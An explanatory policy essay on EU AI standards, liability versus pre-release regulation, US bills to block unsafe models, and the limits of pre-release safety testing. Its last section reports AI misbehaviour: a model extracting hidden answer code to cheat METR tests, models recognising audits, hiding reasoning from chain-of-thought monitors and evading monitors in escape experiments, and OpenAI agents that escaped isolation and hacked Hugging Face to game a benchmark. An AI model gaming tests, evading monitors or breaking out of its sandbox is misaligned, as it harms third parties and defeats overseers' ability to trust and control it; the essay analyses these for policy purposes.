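In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems are a bigger problem than the standards, and that Brussels has "only bought (itself) more time." Smith's point about missing methods gives this argument some support, because another 16 months of drafting may not help if nobody knows how to meet a requirement. But the argument is weaker for the many requested areas, such as keeping logs, that are ordinary engineering.

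The postponement will also have effects after 2027. A system can stay on sale without meeting the new duties if its type and model was on the market before they apply and its design does not change significantly. Under the original timetable, a hiring tool launched in Europe in October 2027 would have had to comply at launch. Under the new one, its maker can keep selling it unchanged after December without complying. Each month of delay adds to the number of systems that may never have to comply.

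### What is still unfinished

Of the ten areas in the Commission's request, only quality management has a cited standard. In October 2026 the experts were still working on the other nine, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its researchers keep up to date. These are:

- risk management
- the quality and governance of datasets
- logging
- transparency towards users
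- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- conformity assessment, meaning how to check a system against the Act

Some standards are much closer to completion than others. Drafts on logging (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*, 2026) and cybersecurity (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18282*, 2026) were circulating by July 2026.

EN 18286 took eleven and a half months to go from the start of its enquiry to citation. At that pace, a draft that entered its enquiry in July 2026 would gain legal effect in about June 2027, giving companies six months to apply it before the Annex III duties begin. A draft that entered its enquiry after mid-December 2026 would come too late for that start date. The fast track could shorten the process, but comments on a difficult draft could lengthen it.

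The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027. If important standards are still missing then, the Commission may have to extend the request or issue another.

### Whether AI standards are in their infancy

By number, AI standards are past their infancy, though people who want to slow AI down often say otherwise. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, counts 44 published standards from the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI and 48 in development. For JTC 21, it lists 18 published documents and 35 in development.

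The totals are a poor measure of maturity because they include vocabularies, technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists. Checking which subjects have a standard at all is a better start, so the table sorts the main documents on the Luxembourg list by subject.

| Subject | Published | Unfinished or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | ISO/IEC 22989 | – |
| Managing AI in a company | ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 | – |
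| Data quality | ISO/IEC 5259 series | European standard on datasets |
| Bias | ISO/IEC TS 12791, for classification and regression | European standard on managing bias |
| Robustness | ISO/IEC 24029 series, for neural networks | European requirements for high-risk systems |
| Generative AI | – | ISO/IEC guidance on its risks and the quality of its outputs |
| AI agents | – | No document with agents in its title |
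| Dangerous capabilities | – | No document on measuring them in its title |

The list covers only major standards, and a general document on testing may contain something useful about agents. Still, the list shows that standards are fairly mature for describing AI and organising a company that builds it, but much less developed for the systems that worry people most, such as agents that act without supervision or models that could help somebody develop a weapon.

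Standards are even further behind for frontier models. By October 2026, the European Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models and instead pointed companies to a voluntary code of practice.

Measurable requirements are also scarce. The Commission asked for "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, but no standard with legal effect under the Act yet specifies how accurate or fair a hiring tool must be. Experts can often agree on how to measure something, but agreeing on a pass mark is harder because it means deciding how much error or inequality is acceptable. That decision can become political, as the argument over America's four-fifths rule shows, and a committee of engineers has no special authority to make it.

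Some of these gaps may be sensible. A standard fixes a method for years, so a committee that acts too soon may lock in a poor one. If experts had started writing a standard around FrontierMath's hardest level on the day it launched and worked at the pace of EN 18286, the test would have become obsolete seven months before the standard was published.

"Infancy" therefore describes the standards for measuring what advanced AI does, but not AI standards as a whole. It is a reason to hold back systems whose risks nobody can yet measure reliably, but little reason to hold back a simple scoring tool when methods for testing it have existed for years.

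### Certifying a company and certifying a model

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages its AI work, not the AI model itself. The auditor checks whether the company has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks, kept records and followed its own procedures. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the organisations that issue the certificates.

To certify a model's behaviour, an assessor would instead run a particular version on a set of cases and compare the results with a pass mark.

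Suppose a vendor sells a hiring tool. A management auditor checks the vendor's records and finds that it tests every model for bias before release. A behavioural assessor runs the latest version and finds an impact ratio of 0.74, below a pass mark of 0.8. Both findings can be correct, because careful procedures do not guarantee a fair result, as the pymetrics case showed.

EN 18286 ties management more closely to the law than ISO/IEC 42001 does. Smith explains that "quality" in the European standard means meeting the AI Act's obligations, and that a provider cannot simply choose from a list of controls, as it can under ISO/IEC 42001. The draft covers a system's whole life, from design and data management to monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. It still assesses the organisation rather than the product, so a provider that follows it is presumed to have a management system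 that meets Article 17 of the Act, but its product is not presumed to be accurate.

Providers of most high-risk systems can assess their own conformity without an outside check. According to Smith's guide, high-risk biometric identification systems require outside assessment, in which an approved body examines the quality management system and continues to monitor it.

Management standards can stay useful when technology moves quickly, because a rule that a company must test every new version can apply to models that nobody has invented yet. A behavioural certificate covers only the version and cases tested, so a developer that updates its model every few months would need a new one each time. Regulators need both kinds of evidence, but the standards system has so far produced mostly management standards, which last longer but provide less information about the product.

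### Objections to the process

The fast track saves time by reducing some of the scrutiny. Normally a working group argues over a draft line by line. Under the October 2025 decision, a small group finishes the delayed drafts, and the working groups receive them "for information and final comments." If a draft then skips the formal vote, comments from the public enquiry go into the next version. A serious mistake found during the enquiry could therefore gain legal effect before the committee corrects it.

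CEN and CENELEC reply that the measure is exceptional and temporary, that the small group is made up of experts already working on the standards, and that the public enquiry remains open to everyone. They have also promised to start on the next version immediately after publication. These protections are reasonable if the errors are minor and the revision arrives quickly, but the first versions have taken so long that companies could be following a flawed standard for some time. The Commission can refuse to cite a poor standard, and member states or the European Parliament can formally object to one after citation.

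Another objection is that companies have too much influence. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that AI standard-setting was "dominated by a few large companies." It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and ensure consultants disclosed their clients. It also called for public access to meeting minutes.

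The European Commission (2025) had already answered a similar criticism by saying that consumer groups, trade unions and equality bodies were taking part much more than they had for other product safety laws. Smith counts 17 organisations with partner or liaison status in the committee, and they can comment on drafts.

Even with a seat, a charity has less influence than a company that can pay several employees to attend meetings for years. EU funding narrows the difference only slightly. The European Commission reports that one programme for experts on digital standards has distributed over €7 million among more than 900 people, which works out to roughly €7,800 each.

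Outsiders can't easily check which side is right. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied in August 2025 that it had no documents showing them. It could list civil society groups that took part, but the list did not show what share of the experts worked for large companies. The drafts are also hard to follow. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) warns readers that confidentiality rules cover all unfinished projects.

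Secrecy matters more here than it would for ordinary industry documents, because the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law. In 2024 the court found an overriding public interest in disclosing the finished texts. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* pointed out in April 2026 that the court did not decide whether the public should also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

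On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration in her ruling on the complaint (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to involve more civil society groups, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open.

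Greater openness need not delay standards much. Bringing more groups into the negotiations could add months, but publishing member lists and meeting minutes should take very little time. The decision came six weeks after the first standard, EN 18286, gained legal effect, so any change will come too late for that standard but could still affect the remaining nine areas.

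## The case for safeguards before wide deployment, and the case against waiting

In the United States, a developer can release a new AI model without waiting for a standard or getting permission. China, by contrast, requires security assessments for systems that influence public opinion or social order, according to *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026). Whether other countries should require safeguards before wide deployment depends on what could go wrong after release and what people lose by waiting.

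### Why act before release

The risk of permanent harm is a reason to hold back some AI systems but not others. If someone uses an AI model to help build a biological weapon, no later law or court ruling can undo the deaths the weapon causes. Most AI harms are less final. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, for example, the company can correct it and pay the customer's fine.

Widely used systems are also hard to withdraw. Developers can't recall published weights, and *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026) repeats a warning from Bengio and colleagues that users can remove the safeguards that came with them. Even a model on the developer's own servers can be awkward to retire. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. OpenAI would presumably have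 been firmer about a dangerous model, but a hospital that relies on a model may be unable to switch it off overnight without putting patients at risk.

The people harmed may never receive compensation. Job applicants may not know why software rejected them, and the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used. If the damage is large enough, the developer could go bankrupt before paying.

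The Ethics Centre, an Australian nonprofit, compares releasing advanced AI before regulating it to releasing an engineered virus without knowing whether it infects people. The comparison fits models with published weights better than models their developers can switch off. It also assumes that someone can test AI for dangerous faults, as a lab can test whether a virus infects people. The argument for acting early depends on such tests, because a delay achieves little if nobody can find the faults.

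### When lawsuits are not enough

Governments could instead let companies release what they like and make them pay for any damage. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identified four factors that determine whether this works better than regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

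A developer knows more about its own model than an official does, and having to pay for accidents gives it a reason to use that knowledge. This is usually an argument for liability, but the developer's advantage is smaller for some AI risks. Government scientists know things about biological and nuclear weapons that they can't share with a company's safety team, so they may be better at recognising a dangerous answer.

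The ability to pay favours ex ante rules when the possible harm is very large. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), treats a company that faces only lawsuits as if each accident would cost it:

Expected payment = chance of a lawsuit × the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller

Suppose an AI model causes $100 billion of harm, its developer has $20 billion, and there is a 50% chance that the victims sue and win. The developer's expected payment is $10 billion, so it has a financial reason to consider only a tenth of the harm. A startup with $1 million that released the same model would have an expected payment of $500,000.

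People are less likely to sue when the harm is hard to trace or spread across many people, and AI harms are often both. A House Democrat has drafted a bill that would make suing easier, Law360 reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Such a law might help a rejected job applicant, but it would do much less about a disaster that bankrupts the developer.

When accidents are rare, liability costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after somebody is hurt, whereas a regulator has to check every product. This is a good reason not to make officials test every chatbot, but a weaker objection to testing frontier models, which only a few companies make.

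Shavell found that combining regulation and liability is often best. The regulator sets a minimum standard, which can be lower than it would be without liability, and the threat of lawsuits pushes riskier companies to do more. New York's hiring audit and federal discrimination liability roughly fit this pattern. But in Shavell's model, companies with too little to lose in court do no more than the standard requires.

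By these conditions, ex ante rules suit risks such as biological weapons, while many everyday harms need only a modest standard backed by lawsuits. But the model assumes that the regulator knows how much each precaution reduces the risk, and nobody knows this with much confidence for frontier AI.

### What waiting costs and what it buys

A short calculation can show when a delay is worthwhile:

Waiting pays if p × q × H > B × d

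Here p is the chance that the model has a serious fault and q is the chance that testing finds it. H is the harm that nobody could repair after release. B is the benefit lost per month of delay, and d is the length of the delay in months.

Suppose a model would produce benefits worth $100 million a month and testing takes three months, so waiting costs $300 million. If there is a 2% chance that the model has a serious fault and a 50% chance that testing would find it, the delay has a 1% chance of preventing the harm. The harm from such a fault must therefore exceed $30 billion for the wait to be worthwhile.

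US transport officials value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so $30 billion is equivalent to about 2,300 deaths. A pandemic could easily cause that much harm, unlike a faulty customer service bot.

The answer changes a lot if the test is poor. In the table, the other numbers stay the same and the test never raises a false alarm.

| Chance that testing finds the fault (q) | Harm needed to justify waiting (H) | Chance that a model which passes still has the fault |
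|---|---|---|
| 50% | $30 billion | 1.0% |
| 25% | $60 billion | 1.5% |
| 10% | $150 billion | 1.8% |
| 1% | $1.5 trillion | Almost 2% |

If a test has a 10% chance of catching a fault in a model, a pass lowers the chance that the model has one only from 2% to 1.8%. If customers take the pass as proof of safety and use the model more carelessly, the test could do more harm than good.

More testing time helps only if it improves the results. Suppose another three months would raise q from 50% to 60%. The wait would cost another $300 million and add only 0.2 percentage points to the chance of preventing the harm, so H would have to exceed $150 billion to justify it.

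The formula overstates the value of waiting in one respect by assuming that a developer will fix every fault it finds. But it leaves out some benefits of waiting. Software companies could use the time to repair weaknesses that the model might help criminals exploit, even if the tests found nothing. If customers can keep using last year's model, B should include only the improvement they go without.

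All the inputs are guesses, and p is probably the hardest to estimate. Someone who thinks the chance of a serious fault is 0.1% instead of 2% would need H to exceed $600 billion to justify waiting, even with a q of 50%. Much of the disagreement about waiting comes from different beliefs about p, which arithmetic can't settle.

Delaying a less dangerous system can also be justified if the test is cheap and reliable. Suppose holding back a hiring tool costs $100,000 a month and a bias audit takes one month. If the tool has a 30% chance of serious bias, and the audit has a 90% chance of finding that bias if it exists, waiting is worthwhile when the bias would cause more than about $370,000 in harm.

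### Two industries that wait for approval

American drug laws followed disasters. In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing its safety. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children. In 1938 Congress began to require companies to provide evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could start selling it after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Thalidomide later caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. In 1962 Congress made companies prove that a new drug worked and wait for FDA approval before selling it.

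Companies now usually test a drug on a small group for safety, then on perhaps a few hundred patients, and then often on thousands. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says this typically takes seven to eight years. The delay harms patients when a good drug reaches them late or never. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs, although critics pointed out that the number had started to fall before 1962.

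A trial can measure whether a drug helps because the drug is a fixed substance with a stated use, but a general-purpose AI model has no fixed list of uses, and its developer may change it every few months. A seven-year approval process starting in March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, would have kept the model from the public until 2030. Drug trials are also a poor guide to testing for misuse, because their participants are not trying to cause harm with the drug.

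The aviation industry did more to bring about its own regulation. Its leaders lobbied for the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which introduced federal checks on aircraft and pilots, because they thought flying would never become a large business until the public trusted it. A manufacturer must now show through analysis, ground tests and test flights that a new design meets Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) standards. For an airliner, any catastrophic failure should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Certifying a new type commonly takes five years or more, which also delays safer or quieter designs.

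Engineers can estimate such small probabilities because they understand how most aircraft parts fail, but nobody can estimate them for a frontier model. Wasi and colleagues point out that a model may respond differently to prompts that its certification did not cover.

Approval does not guarantee safety in aviation either. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX after delegating part of the work to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the fleet, but they could not withdraw an AI model whose weights were already public.

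### The case against waiting

Delay can also cause permanent harm. If a new model would help doctors diagnose cancer, some patients may die because of a three-month wait, and their families can't sue anyone for the delay. These deaths are much harder to see than deaths from a reckless release, so a regulator who fears public blame may be too cautious.

Amodei makes a similar argument about medicines. He wants the FDA to accept AI simulations in place of some trials once the simulations work, because he expects AI to produce more promising drugs than the current system can handle. Yet he wants stricter checks on AI itself. The two positions are compatible because a bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, while a dangerous model can harm people who have never used it.

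Staged release can reduce the cost of waiting. The developer gives a model first to its own testers, then to selected customers and finally to the public, widening access only if no serious problem appears. If the selected customers receive 60% of the benefit, a three-month wait costs $120 million instead of $300 million, and the harm needed to justify the wait falls from $30 billion to $12 billion. These customers may also find faults the testers missed, though they could be harmed.

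OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published progressively larger versions between February and November, and reported no strong evidence of misuse before it released the largest. Staged release is less useful for judging the risk of rare catastrophes. A few hundred vetted customers probably won't include a terrorist, so months without an incident are weak evidence of what a terrorist could do with the model.

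Another objection is that lawmakers don't know enough to write good rules. Amodei concedes that this was true of AI in 2023 and 2024, when laws might have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. He argues that the risks have since become clear, citing Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can threaten cybersecurity. Amodei runs a company that sells such models, but his concession about 2023 and 2024 makes his case more credible.

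A law that requires testing without specifying the test can stay up to date. But if nobody has a good test for a particular risk, q will stay low no matter how often officials revise the procedure.

Rules can also protect large companies from competition. An assessment that costs $10 million adds 1% to the cost of a $1 billion model but doubles the cost of a $10 million one. Wasi and colleagues warn that standards can entrench dominant companies when smaller ones can't afford to comply. Amodei proposes to address this by testing only models above a threshold of training compute. That would spare most small developers, although any company that wanted to challenge the leaders would eventually have to cross the threshold.

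Rules made in advance can even encourage new companies to enter a market. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, point out that courts make mistakes, so a company can't predict what a lawsuit might cost and may not enter. A clear safety standard reduces this risk if companies that meet it face smaller penalties or none. But those companies then have less incentive to do more than the standard requires, and Shavell saw that incentive as the benefit of keeping liability alongside regulation.

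In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer says governments should allow new technologies by default and deal with problems as they arise, unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. He argues that people learn by experimenting, and that policies designed around worst-case scenarios can prevent the best outcomes. His main example is the internet. In the 1990s, American policymakers let companies launch online services without prior approval, and many of those services proved useful in ways that no licensing office would have predicted.

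Few of those early services could have caused a catastrophe. Thierer accepts that some precaution may be justified when harm would be tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. The argument for testing whether frontier models can help people build biological weapons is similar.

People still disagree over whether critics should have to prove that a model is dangerous or the developer should have to prove that it is safe. Critics would need access to the model before release, and the developer controls that access. But a developer who has to prove that a general-purpose model is safe for every use may never be able to release anything. A reasonable compromise is to make the developer give outside testers access before release, but allow the release unless they find a serious problem.

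### Proposals to block a release

State laws on frontier AI have not gone this far. Those in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI.

Amodei called for a federal system modelled on the FAA. Independent testers would examine every model above the compute threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could accelerate the other dangers. The testers could work for a government agency or for government-authorised private organisations. If they found unacceptable risks, the government could block the model's release, subject to protections against political favouritism.

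Anthropic later gave lawmakers a draft bill with a narrower power. Bloomberg, citing Politico, reported in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) that the bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI that had escaped human control. A judge in Washington would decide, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

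The word "imminent" could matter more than either number. Suppose testers find a fault that has a 2% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $2 billion, far more than the $300 million cost of a three-month delay, but a judge might not consider a 2% chance imminent.

The draft bill also appears to put the burden of proof on the government, as the 1938 drug law did. That makes it weaker than the FAA system Amodei took as a model, under which an airline can't carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until the agency has certified it. The bill is closer to Thierer's position, because release remains the default.

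Tech Times' *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that critics have called the draft autocratic and accused technology companies of dictating acceptable body counts. Safety agencies routinely put a value on lives, so setting a number is not unusual in itself, but it is more troubling that one of the companies the law would regulate proposed it. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, complained that technology executives write the laws that govern them and fund the politicians who vote on those laws.

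Senators have been negotiating a separate bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). The government could block models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Negotiators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This power would partly solve the problem of access, because the developer would have to produce the evidence.

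Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the main dispute was over who would run the tests. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to run them. Her proposal would make the most sense for biological and nuclear risks, where government scientists know the most. The bill would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, so a weak federal law could leave people with less protection than they have now.

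In September 2026, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump still opposed regulation. The same day, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). By the end of the month, the main Senate talks had stalled, and the committee's Republican chair, Ted Cruz, said the two parties had not yet agreed on a bill (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

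In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91% of Americans wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI. Almost anyone can support guardrails in general, so the result does not measure how many people would accept a three-month wait for a product they wanted. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but Trump could still veto any bill they pass.

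## How models are tested before release, and where the tests fall short

AI developers test a new model before release and usually publish the results in a system card, a document that also describes the model's faults and safeguards. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 is a good example of this process.

### From training to release

Anthropic saves copies of a model at several points during training. The company's *System Card* (2026) for two slightly older models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also mentions a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Testing that version shows what a criminal could get from the model if every safeguard failed.

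The company then compares the results with the thresholds in its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

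Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Both thresholds require judgement, unlike the four-fifths rule, where anyone can compare a ratio with 0.8. Anthropic concluded from a set of tests that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the older model below CB-2. But Anthropic had been somewhat uncertain about Mythos 5.1 too, so part of the case for placing Opus 5.5 below CB-2 depends on an earlier judgement that could be wrong. Anthropic also writes the thresholds, and its *Risk Report* (2026) listed an updated one for novel weapons in August.

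Anthropic released Opus 5.5 even though it reached CB-1, with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. For some models, Anthropic offers different safeguards to different users. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and blocks risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser limits for vetted users. Anthropic (2026) had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the same way.

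Programs called classifiers do much of the blocking by screening conversations for dangerous content. Because dangerous conversations are rare, even an accurate classifier blocks more harmless conversations than dangerous ones. Suppose 10 conversations in a million are dangerous, and a classifier catches all 10 but also wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It will block about 5,010 conversations, only 10 of which are dangerous.

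This gives developers a reason to loosen safeguards after release. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, although it still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology. In the invented example, the same cut would leave about 750 blocks. That would be a clear improvement if the classifier still caught all 10 dangerous conversations, but outsiders can't easily check whether it does. Because a system card describes the safeguards a model had at launch, later changes can also make it out of date within months.

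Testers also look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical jailbreak in Opus 5.5. Safeguards in general have become harder to break. According to the UK government, the time testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to find a jailbreak that worked on almost any request rose from minutes to several hours for a later generation of models. They still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. Needing several hours of expert work will deter casual users but probably not a determined group.

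Two outside organisations, Frontier Design and METR, tested Opus 5.5 before release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). METR (2026) had access for ten business days and used five tasks to study whether the model could dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR did not test the model's biological skills or check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text.

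The last step is the decision to release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the process for an earlier model in his post *Claude Opus 4.6*. One team evaluates the model, another criticises the findings, and the results go to a Responsible Scaling Officer. Then Amodei, the chief executive, "decides whatever he wants." The wording is unkind, but no outside body had to approve the decision.

According to the system card for Opus 5.5, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers get. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this result, but it released the card on the same day as the model, so independent experts could not use the card to argue for a delay.

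### Saturated tests and cheating models

Safety tests can become saturated, as FrontierMath did. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could plan and run a covert influence campaign, the helpful-only version scored in the range the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic considered the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people.

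Both reasons are sensible. A high score on an easy test proves neither that a model is dangerous nor that it is safe. When a test stops working, somebody has to decide what to assume until a better one exists, and here the developer made that decision about its own product.

Cheating can make a result even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The model exploited faults in the tests and, in one case, extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

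| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considered none of them robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. Because its own measurement had failed, METR, an independent tester, had to rely partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the model's developer.

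### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is useful only if a model behaves the same way in the test as in real use. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about its test environment. In its August risk report, Anthropic listed as a limitation of its analysis that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

In the previous section's example of a three-month delay, testing had a 50% chance of finding a serious fault. If the model recognises 40% of the tests that would have revealed the fault, and behaves well in them, that chance falls to 30%. The harm needed to justify the delay then rises from $30 billion to $50 billion, which weakens the case for waiting even though the model is no less dangerous.

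Good test results are also ambiguous. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI caught and reported it, because this suggested the company would also notice something worse. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, because the models could have learned to avoid detection.

Three months later, Opus 5.5 scored better than any earlier model on Anthropic's automated behaviour audit. This may be because it behaves better or because it is better at recognising when it is being audited. Anthropic has tried to distinguish between these explanations by studying activity inside its models and adding test scenarios based on real incidents, but it acknowledges that its tests have limits.

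### Reasoning that is harder to see

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers often use a second AI model to read this text and look for signs of cheating or deception. The method works only if the text contains the reasoning that matters.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) found that monitoring is becoming less reliable because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. AISI also told models to escape from deliberately weak simulated environments, and recent models were more likely to get past a monitor that saw only their actions. The models were following instructions, so the experiment tested their abilities, not whether they would choose to escape.

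The institute had warned in May that oversight was likely to become harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December some of the changes had come faster than the institute anticipated. In September, Anthropic had found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling its visible reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. The company called this "weak evidence" that the model might be harder to monitor.

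AISI thinks other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. Developers can at least avoid making the problem worse by not penalising a model for writing down bad intentions, because a penalised model may learn to leave them out and keep acting on them. METR praised OpenAI for not training its models with such penalties.

### Too little time

Outside testers have to follow the developer's schedule. METR had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 three weeks later, so a group that needed a month to test each model would still have been testing the first when the second came out.

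More testing time would help with tasks that take days to run or score, but it would help less with finding out whether a model has learned to hide bad behaviour from its developer's monitors. METR considers this impossible to check in an ordinary test before release, because the tester would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Risks before release

A review before release protects the public only if the model can't do serious harm before then. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate and get online. They broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity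 to a research model that the company did not intend to release.

The agents were largely trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Many agents kept hacking after they had found the answers because they expected the scoring system to check their methods too. OpenAI's version didn't check methods, so the extra hacking didn't raise their scores.

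OpenAI had safeguards that could have reduced the danger but had not applied them to these tests. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT, models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI also had monitors that could read the agents' reasoning, and it estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

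People missed warnings too. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI's staff realised only afterwards that their models were responsible, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company announced its involvement on 21 July, a day after describing a separate incident in which a model had escaped its test environment and posted on the coding site GitHub.

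The power to block unsafe releases, as proposed in bills before Congress, would not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI had no plans to release the main model involved. A rule covering such a model would have to apply when the developer starts training it, testing it or letting staff use it.

The Hugging Face breach was one of many incidents. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Because the count depends on what OpenAI noticed and chose to publish, it doesn't show how often agents misbehave or that OpenAI's models are worse than those of companies that publish less.

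Outside testers have also caused accidents. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a contractor called Irregular mistakenly gave a social network company's model internet access during a test. Anthropic blamed the same mistake for three cases in which its models hacked outside companies. In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. Giving a model realistic tools makes a test more informative, but it also gives the model more ways to do damage.

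The danger may grow if companies keep their strongest models to themselves. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' best internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some staff wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Outsiders can't test these models to check the employees' fears, but the July breach makes those fears plausible.

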